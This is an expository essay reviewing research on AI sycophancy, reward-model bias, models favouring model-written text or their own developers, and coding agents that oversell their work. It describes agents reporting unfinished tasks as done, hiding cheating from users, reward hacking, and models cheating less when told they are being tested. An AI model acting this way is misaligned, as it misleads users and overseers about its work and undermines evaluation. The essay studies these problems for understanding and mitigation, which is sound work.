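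ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings may be an especially risky kind of feedback because they come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy, since a user with a misconception will think an answer that endorses it is right, while an independent rater may not share the misconception. They have not tested this conjecture, but they did test how selection acts on a reward model's preferences. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers were sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on prompts where it scored correction higher.

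A reward model usually has several such preferences at once, and some are easier to remove than others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five public reward models, four recent and one older. For each of three kinds of bias, they collected two sets of answers that differed mainly in one respect, such as length, and averaged the reward model's internal activity over each set. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, then subtracted the part of the activity along that direction before the model computed its score.

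The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or padded. The older model favoured padding. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, but these models penalised long answers enough to rank some short wrong answers above long correct ones. Subtracting the direction reduced both biases.

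All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hesitant one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. With the direction removed, the models still scored plain statements higher on questions they judged correctly, but scored hesitant ones higher on questions they got wrong. The third bias concerned the order of the options in a list, and the method clearly reduced it in three of the five models. Removing all three biases together lowered average accuracy on a standard test of reward models only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

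Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the older model did worst. When the user suggested the right answer, the models agreed between 60% and almost 100% of the time. Whenever subtracting a direction for agreement reduced the harmful agreement, it also reduced the helpful kind or caused other problems. This makes sense because users are often right, so a reward model that ignored their suggestions would lose useful information.

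Reward models' preference for the style of particular language models also seemed too complex for this method. The correlation between a reward model's scores and how closely answers matched one language model's typical style averaged only about 0.1, but it was 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of models.

These results show that sycophancy is hard to remove with one simple method, but other methods may still work. Shapira and colleagues derive a different correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. But the correction requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and a model trained to score well may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Fein and colleagues also tested mostly questions with checkable answers, whereas much of the flattery in the April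 update concerned plans, feelings and ideas.

The preferences are also linked to each other. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore accidentally encourage endorsement. However, in their own experiment with such a penalty, the one that made a small model overconfident, sycophancy did not change significantly.

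They also proved that a tester cannot tell from a reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, developers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use it to choose among a model's answers, and then measure the other biases as well. For the same reason, examining each of OpenAI's reward signals separately would not be enough.

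### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do, and how this affects users. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

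The 49% figure combines three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 48% more. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deception or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The 49% seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

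The rates count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, and many did neither. For the general requests, the typical model gave 885 such answers, fewer than a third of the total. The study therefore shows that models lean heavily towards approval when they take a side, but not that they approve of half of everything they read.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum where the community had blamed the person asking, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. Afterwards, all participants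 rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

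The changes are differences between participants who received endorsement and those who received criticism. Neither the tone of the reply nor a label attributing it to a person or an AI significantly affected either rating. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better and were more willing to use the same source again. If developers train models on ratings like these, they will make the models more sycophantic.

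The study has two main limitations. It measured intentions after a single session and did not check whether participants later apologised. It also compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any AI.

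### Is this still a mild bias?

A single endorsing reply is usually mild. The effect in the live chats was half a point on a seven-point scale, and a friend who said "you did what was right for you" would hardly seem dangerous. But a model that sides with the person at fault in half of all such disputes is far from human judgement. These small acts of sycophancy add up to a large bias, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update.

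These small harms do not always cancel out between people. If two friends quarrel and each asks a chatbot for advice, both may be told they were right. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each friend independently apologises with the probabilities from the written messages, 75% after criticism and 50% after endorsement. The chance that neither apologises then rises from about 6% when both are criticised to 25% when both are endorsed. The two biased answers interact even though they come from separate conversations, because one flattered friend does limited damage if the other is willing to apologise first.

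Other effects of sycophancy may be serious even for one person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Some of these people talked to the chatbot for many hours a day, so repetition may have contributed. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already lonely or unwell may also use a chatbot more.

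The April model's flattery was blatant, which may be why the model lasted only a few days. Users complained at once and shared absurd examples. GG, the less blatant version, became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. In August, GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, replaced GPT-4o as the default. Some users then complained that the new model was cold, and by October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that it was not connecting with people. OpenAI began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

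### Evidence that chatbots moderate their users

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot, on average, moved people away from the direction they already leaned, not further toward it as might be expected. The study gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. People first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

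The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet it reduced the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought the chatbot would widen the gap. It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. These effects probably occurred because the chatbot gave people useful facts and arguments they had not considered, and these outweighed the flattery.

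The more sycophantic chatbot, however, favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points and moderated people's choices significantly less, leaving the gap about the same as with no chatbot. The greater sycophancy thus cancelled most or all of the moderating effect. A chatbot less sycophantic than usual might moderate people more, but the experiment did not include one. A bias can do harm compared with a better assistant, even if people are still better off than with no assistant.

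The experiment differs from the one by Cheng and colleagues in ways that could explain the contrast. It had a group without AI, which theirs lacked. Its decisions also gave people little reason to defend themselves, whereas someone who has hurt a friend wants to hear that they were justified. In such a conflict, there may also be few neutral facts to counter the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot with the usual level of sycophancy to a critical one. Both results would make sense if people like some validation but not an extreme amount. Competition between companies would then discourage blatant flattery but leave the milder kind in place. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy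 over time across 54 other models.

The evidence on political opinions is mixed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. The conversations shifted people's views in a similar way to the polls. The polls had also reduced the division between political parties, but the study found no evidence that the conversations did.

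Burn-Murdoch reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis from March 2026. He used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how the main chatbots steer political conversations. All of them led people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts, even after he allowed for sycophancy. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Steering a conversation also doesn't necessarily change someone's views for long.

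If Burn-Murdoch is correct, chatbots also have a political bias. He found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, moves most people slightly to the right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek move most people slightly to the left. Nudging most users in the same direction shifts the group's average opinion, but sycophancy towards people on both sides could leave that average unchanged while making each side more certain that it is right.

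## Language models that favour text written by language models

Self-preference can affect which products, papers or people a model picks when it has only their descriptions. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person (an advert, an abstract or a plot summary) and others by five language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models were then shown one human and one model description of the same item, presented as two different items, and had to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy.

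The researchers tried to keep the content equal. The models wrote adverts from a list of features that GPT-4 had taken from the human advert, and abstracts from the full text of the paper, at roughly the original length. For films, the models had only the title and year. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. They compared human text only with text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

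| Item | Writer of the model version | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for GPT-3.5's films. The human rates may also be slightly too low for a fair comparison, because people could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. In the study's first version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), no-preference answers counted against the model's text. Leaving them out raises the human rate for GPT-3.5's products from 29% to 34%, which narrows the gap only slightly. The rate for its paper abstracts rises from 46% to 53%, which removes about half of the gap.

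### Own text, or any model's text?

These results don't show that a model favours its own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) arranged them in grids of five writers by five choosers. After adjusting for each writer's overall popularity and each chooser's general preference for model text, it found that models favoured their own text by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Shuffling the choosers' labels produced a difference at least that large in 17 of 120 arrangements, so it could easily be chance. The design would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points.

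All five models, by contrast, favoured model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the findings, but his calculations use the original study's public data. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

A preference for text from closely related models may lie between the two. Judge models in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never scored their own output, but Żatuchin reports that they still favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. His own data showed no sign of this effect, but it included only one pair of models from the same family, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

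### Self-preference in hiring

Many job applicants now polish their résumés with a language model, and many employers use one to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 real résumés from before such models were widely used. They removed the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves, and had nine models each write a replacement of typical human length from the rest of the résumé. They then asked each model whether its own summary or the human one was stronger.

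The study reports bias as how often a model picked its own version minus how often it picked the other. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and content, the gap was still 67 to 82 points for five of the larger models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 means it would pick its own summary over an equally good human one about 91% of the time. Smaller models showed much less bias, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, showed none.

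The pattern was weaker and less consistent between models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by 69 points before the adjustment and 15.5 after it, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. These results fit a preference that models share better than a preference by each model for its own text.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. Every round had five candidates, each entered once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge chose four of the ten entries for interview. Its own versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere the study uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, so these figures may understate the relative advantage.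 However, real applicants differ in experience as well as wording, which should make wording matter less.

The researchers tried two countermeasures. In the first, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to consider only quality. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models with little self-preference.

| Judge | Gap at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
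|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Two extra voters who tossed coins would also halve the gap, so the vote may not be the better remedy it appears to be. They would both disagree with the judge, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time. This would also halve the judge's ability to tell a good summary from a bad one. An employer would need to check that the small models improve the decision rather than just add noise.

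### Perhaps model-written text is simply better

Many people write poor adverts and clumsy résumés. If models choose model-written text because it is clearer, that is good judgement rather than bias.

Human ratings can help check whether models favour model-written text because it is better. Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people chose the model's version as an upper limit on how much of the preference quality could explain. The limit is approximate because there were only six raters per kind of item. It suggests that quality could explain little of the preference for model-written adverts, which people mostly disliked, but much of the preference for GPT-4's abstracts, which people also liked. Xu and colleagues paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 all tended to choose their own summary even where the raters had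 preferred the human one. When the alternative came from another model, the ratings gave no significant evidence of self-preference, but the estimates were very imprecise, with one ranging from −22 to +47 points.

Researchers can also try to match the quality of the texts, as Xu and colleagues did with their statistical adjustment. Word counts and measures of tone capture quality only partly, so some real differences in quality may remain. A more direct approach is to change the style and keep the content. *Beyond the Surface* (Żatuchin, Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so at least that part of the preference depended on style.

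When questions have known correct answers, it is possible to check whether a model's preference for its own answers is justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

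The 86% may overstate self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise the solution either, and might favour another model's wrong answer just as much. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model, and counted only the extra support for the judge's own mistakes as self-preference. In the paper's version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers about 34%. The 20-point difference is a sizeable bias, though it is based on only 20 questions.

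Across nine datasets and 16 models, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models and in certain tasks. Most models still showed it on general knowledge questions, but it nearly disappeared in mathematics.

The control also raises doubts about an influential early explanation. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that models prefer their own text partly because they can recognise it. "Recognise" meant only that a model can tell its text from others', and did not imply that it has a notion of itself. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this to some extent without special training, and when the researchers trained models further, self-recognition and self-preference rose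 together linearly. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On summaries that were worse than the alternative, both models supported their own 18 to 23 points less than they supported other models', the reverse of self-preference.

Żatuchin's review cites two further studies that found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own text. It also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which is text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, and probably also the writing of other models trained on similar data. Judges could therefore favour model text because it is familiar, without recognising it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

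Little evidence therefore remains that models favour their own answers over equally bad answers from other models. But Roytburg and colleagues compared models with other models, so their control doesn't test for a preference that all models share. The preference for model-written text over human text remains large where human raters prefer the human text, especially for adverts and résumés.

The product experiment gives a further reason to doubt that the quality of model-written text could justify preferring it. The task was to recommend a product, and a more fluent advert is weak evidence of a better product. Because the products being compared were identical, choosing by style harmed only the seller with the plainer advert, not the buyer. It would harm the buyer if style outweighed a real difference between products, which this experiment did not test.

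### When a judge picks the training data

The effect of a judge model's preference for certain text can compound if its choices determine what later models learn. Suppose a judge selects training examples from a pool in which half the texts are in its own style and half are in another style that is just as good. It prefers its own style at odds of 1.1 to 1, so it keeps 11 texts in that style for every 10 in the other. The next model learns to write in the two styles in the same ratio, its output becomes the next pool, and a judge with the same preference selects from it. Each round multiplies the ratio of the preferred style to the other by 1.1, so after t rounds it is 1.1^t to 1.

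| Rounds | Odds | Share in the judge's style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 20 | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |

Nobody who inspected a single round would worry about a shift of two points. But the total shift depends on how the judge is assumed to select text. If it instead compares random pairs and keeps the winner of each, its preference matters only when a pair contains both styles, which happens at most half the time, and the share of its preferred style reaches 62% after ten rounds, not 72%. That share could grow faster if the judge kept only its few highest-rated texts, because strict selection magnifies small differences.

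The size of the preference is also uncertain. Żatuchin's estimate of a model's preference for its own text corresponds to odds of about 1.05 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. The preference for GPT-4's adverts over human ones corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1, although some of that might be because GPT-4's adverts were better. The loop therefore threatens human styles of writing more than the styles of rival models.

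The split between the two styles would stay even if about 4.5% of each round's training data were new text in the other style. Developers could also measure the judge's preference and give texts in the style it favours correspondingly less weight, or select texts by another measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. If texts in the other style were better and the judge detected this, its preference for quality could outweigh its preference for style. Switching to another company's judge would help if the first judge favours its own text, but not if both judges favour the same style.

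### Favouring the developer

A model might also favour the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable the models were in general and how bad each story was. On a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

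The study can't establish whether the companies intended these biases, caused them by accident or had no direct part in them. For all four companies, the newest model was the least biased, but this may be because newer models have really improved or because they are better at noticing tests. Models acting as judges did not favour their makers, but they were not told which company's model had written each answer.

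In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, and varied only which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but carried different labels. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, while OpenAI's Codex gave higher grades to those labelled as GPT-4o's on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

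Many programs need an outside service for storage, messaging or translation, so a model that writes code can favour its own provider's products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task for which several companies offer comparable services. They measured how much more often a model chose its own provider's service than three unaffiliated models did. Six of ten affiliated models showed a significant bias when they wrote a single piece of code, and the bias was generally stronger when they worked as agents on ten-file projects. Models also tended to keep using the provider they chose first. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba in only 4.5% of first files, but when it did, Alibaba's services made up 78% of its choices in later files that had no technical need for them.

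These tendencies don't rise and fall together across companies.

| Developer | Plays down its controversies | Favours it in the investment question | Chooses its services in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No evidence | Slight bias against | Up to 39 points more often |
| OpenAI | Slightly | No | Up to 18 points more often |
| Anthropic | Slightly | Yes | Not tested |

For OpenAI, the last column counts Microsoft's services, because the two companies are close partners. The comparison is rough because the studies mostly tested different versions of the models, and no study calculated a correlation between self-preference and favouring the developer. Within Claude, several biases towards Anthropic appeared together, in investment questions, career advice and grading. A general loyalty to the developer might explain those biases, but not why Google's models choose Google's services so often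 while showing no sign of defending the company's reputation. Familiarity with the provider's documentation could explain the choice of services in code, though Catal and colleagues did not test for causes.

### Favouring copies of itself

Tests of how models treat copies of themselves have given different results again. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) offered OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 a trade that would end its run but give another agent 10,000 extra credits. The model accepted nearly half the time when the prompt described the other agent as its continuation, and less often under other descriptions. The study found no sign that the model cooperated with copies because it could predict what they would do. It mostly tried to earn as many credits as possible for itself.

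What a model treats as itself can also vary. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared variants of models that identified with different things, such as a single running instance, the model's weights or a goal. Each variant tended to protect whatever it identified with. A preference for a certain prose style doesn't involve an idea of self, so a model could easily have that preference without the tendency to protect itself, or the reverse.

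### How advantages can shift without any wish for power

Each time a model with a slight bias towards fluent, predictable text screens applicants or suppliers, it moves a few opportunities from people who write for themselves to people who use a model. This requires no plan, no allies and no representation of AI systems as having interests. The model doesn't even have to detect that a machine wrote the text.

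At first, most of the benefit goes to people and companies. Laurito and colleagues describe a "gate tax", the price applicants would have to pay for a good writing model to compete on equal terms. If everyone paid it, no applicant would have an advantage, but the companies that sell the models would still collect the money. The researchers also consider a more speculative future in which AI agents make and accept offers and the best models are not for sale. The agents might then trade increasingly with each other, simply because each favoured the others' proposals.

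Small losses can compound for both job applicants and suppliers. Someone who misses an interview also misses the experience that would have strengthened the next application, and a supplier whose first offer is rejected by a model has a shorter record to show the next buyer. Economists usually reply, with an argument Laurito and colleagues trace to Gary Becker, that under perfect competition employers who turn away good people lose out to those who hire them. But that requires some employers to choose differently. If most of them screen with models that share the same bias, rejected applicants will have few other employers to turn to.

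## AI agents that oversell their work and copy each other's cheating

Small biases can build up more over a long task than in a single answer or ranking. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor and a web browser, sometimes for hours without supervision. In the Redwood Research essay of April 2026, Greenblatt describes how such agents behaved when he used them for his own work. He mostly discusses two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks, they stopped early and reported that they had finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without making this clear.

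### Unfinished work that looks finished

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran tasks concurrently, so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add any way to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

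Several of his other examples follow this pattern. An agent setting up computers ran a script that printed errors, then reported that the job was done. Another built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. It showed him a tidy sample without comment, but found the flaw at once when he asked whether it noticed any issues. He also wrote a program that let an agent stop only after it said it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes said so when it hadn't.

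The cheating was mostly reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Greenblatt once had several agents try to improve the same number in parallel, and one of them cheated blatantly. The agent he asked to merge their approaches did not mention the cheating, so he lost time tuning a mixture that included it. When asked, the agent immediately acknowledged the cheating. On some kinds of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of its attempts.

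A second copy of the model can review the first one's work, and Greenblatt finds that this helps in simple cases. In harder ones, the reviewer often overrates the work because of the worker's write-up. Attempts that cheat can also look better than honest ones, so choosing between attempts by their reviews may favour cheating. Suppose one attempt in ten cheats and a cheating attempt always gets the best review. If a developer runs eight attempts and keeps the best-reviewed one, the chance of keeping one that cheated is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

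This evidence comes mainly from one researcher's use of the models, with some impressions from other people. Greenblatt gives few counts, and he points out that these problems are more common in his work because he gives the models tasks near the limit of their ability, with little supervision, and often where nobody can easily check the result. He also admits that it's often unclear whether a model failed through misalignment or lack of ability. The models' honest answers to direct questions suggest that lack of ability was not the whole problem, though a direct question may also lead a model to check something for the first time.

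*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model from June 2026, and found six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and took steps to hide something. In five of them, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The catalogue shows that such incidents happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

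### How grading could teach each habit

Greenblatt calls the overall pattern apparent-success-seeking. He suspects that "a kludge of motivations" produces much of it, though the name suggests a single motive. He does not think the models are sabotaging their work on purpose.

He mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check work, which can give a higher score to an agent that skips part of a task without saying so. In an invented example, an agent has finished everything except one hard part, which it would get right 60% of the time. The grader gives 1 point for work that seems complete and 0.4 for work with a visible gap or error. If the agent attempts the hard part, it averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it skips the part without saying so, and the grader notices 30% of such omissions, it averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If it skips the part and admits it, it gets 0.4.

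Training on these scores would make the agent more likely to skip the hard part without saying so. If the grader noticed more than 40% of omissions, attempting the hard part would become worthwhile. But admitting an omission would still never raise the agent's average score, because it gets 0.4 for certain if it admits the gap and at least 0.4 on average if it doesn't. To teach honesty as well as effort, the developers would have to score admitted gaps higher than those the grader discovers.

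Greenblatt guesses that the other habits come from different flaws in grading. An agent could learn to stop early if long answers were penalised, or if runs that exceeded their limit counted as failures. If failed tests usually went with low scores, an agent could learn to write narrow tests that are sure to pass instead of thorough ones. Developers may also have penalised agents for altering tests, a common way to cheat, and so made the agent in the first example reluctant to replace code that the old tests relied on. A long list of achievements might impress the grader. Each habit makes the work look more successful than it is, so their effects add up, even if no part of the model represents "looking successful" as an aim.

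If the habits are separate, they should be able to change separately. Greenblatt's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gives a little support for this. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but he saw it cheat much more. However, he had also moved on to tasks that invite cheating, and Opus 4.6 could hold five times as much text in its working context, which by itself lets it work longer before stopping.

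### One behaviour, several possible motives

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model also explains why a kludge is so hard to tell from a single goal. The internal processes most likely to control a trained AI are those whose actions did the most to get them selected in training, whatever the motive.

An agent that makes a faulty program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code might be a fitness-seeker that wants a high score, a schemer that wants power later, or a kludge with a habit of writing in expected answers. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that the best-adapted version of each would behave identically in training. By Bayes' rule, behaviour that is equally likely under each explanation leaves their relative odds unchanged, so someone who began by thinking a kludge and a single goal equally likely should still think so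 after a million training runs.

The explanations make different predictions only where the motives would lead to different actions. Suppose developers tell an agent that today's grader deducts points for long lists of achievements. A reward-seeking agent, which pursues whatever was scored highly in training whether or not it serves the task, should stop writing such lists at once. An agent that writes them out of habit would probably keep doing so, at least for a while.

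In November 2026, a researcher who writes as peralice ran a similar small test on two newer Anthropic models, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it.

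Fable 5.1 seems to cheat more out of habit, since it did so almost regardless of who might be watching. Fable 5.2 seems to consider what an evaluator wants, which could indicate a more general motive. But a narrow habit of behaving carefully in tests would have the same effect, and so would a sincere attempt to follow instructions, if the model took the extra line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. A convincing test would need many changes like that extra line, including some where the action that scores well differs from the one that looks honest.

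The distinction matters because the two kinds of agent would behave differently in situations unlike their training. Mallen expects a very capable reward-seeker to find new ways of obtaining reward, including manipulating people. A kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently. He also says the model leaves out how an AI system's motives change when it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection. The model also doesn't cover what agents might learn from one another after training, as people do through culture.

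### A small chance at every step

An agent with only small biases can still do a lot of damage by repeating them. Suppose that at each step of a task an agent has a 1% chance of taking a shortcut it doesn't report, such as skipping a check or making up a missing figure. If the steps are independent, the chance that it takes at least one shortcut in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the average number is two. A reviewer who checks ten steps at random has less than a 10% chance of finding any.

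Doing one step carefully does not make up for skipping another, whereas overpayments and underpayments can offset each other. Agents also tend to get longer tasks as they improve, so the number of steps they skip per task may not fall even if they skip a smaller share of steps.

| Chance of a shortcut per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | almost certain |
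| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The entries give the chance of at least one shortcut, and they depend heavily on the assumption that shortcuts are independent. If an agent takes shortcuts at 20% of steps in one task out of twenty and none in the others, its average rate is still 1% per step, but only 5% of its 200-step tasks contain any shortcuts, and those contain about 40 each. Greenblatt's observations suggest some clustering, because he mostly saw agents skip the hard parts and cut corners late in a task. Clustered shortcuts spoil fewer projects and are easier to find in the affected ones.

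If each shortcut has a 5% chance of invalidating the result, an agent that takes an average of two per task will ruin roughly one task in ten. That would be tolerable for many uses, but not for work that other people will build on without checking it.

### From overselling to serious harm

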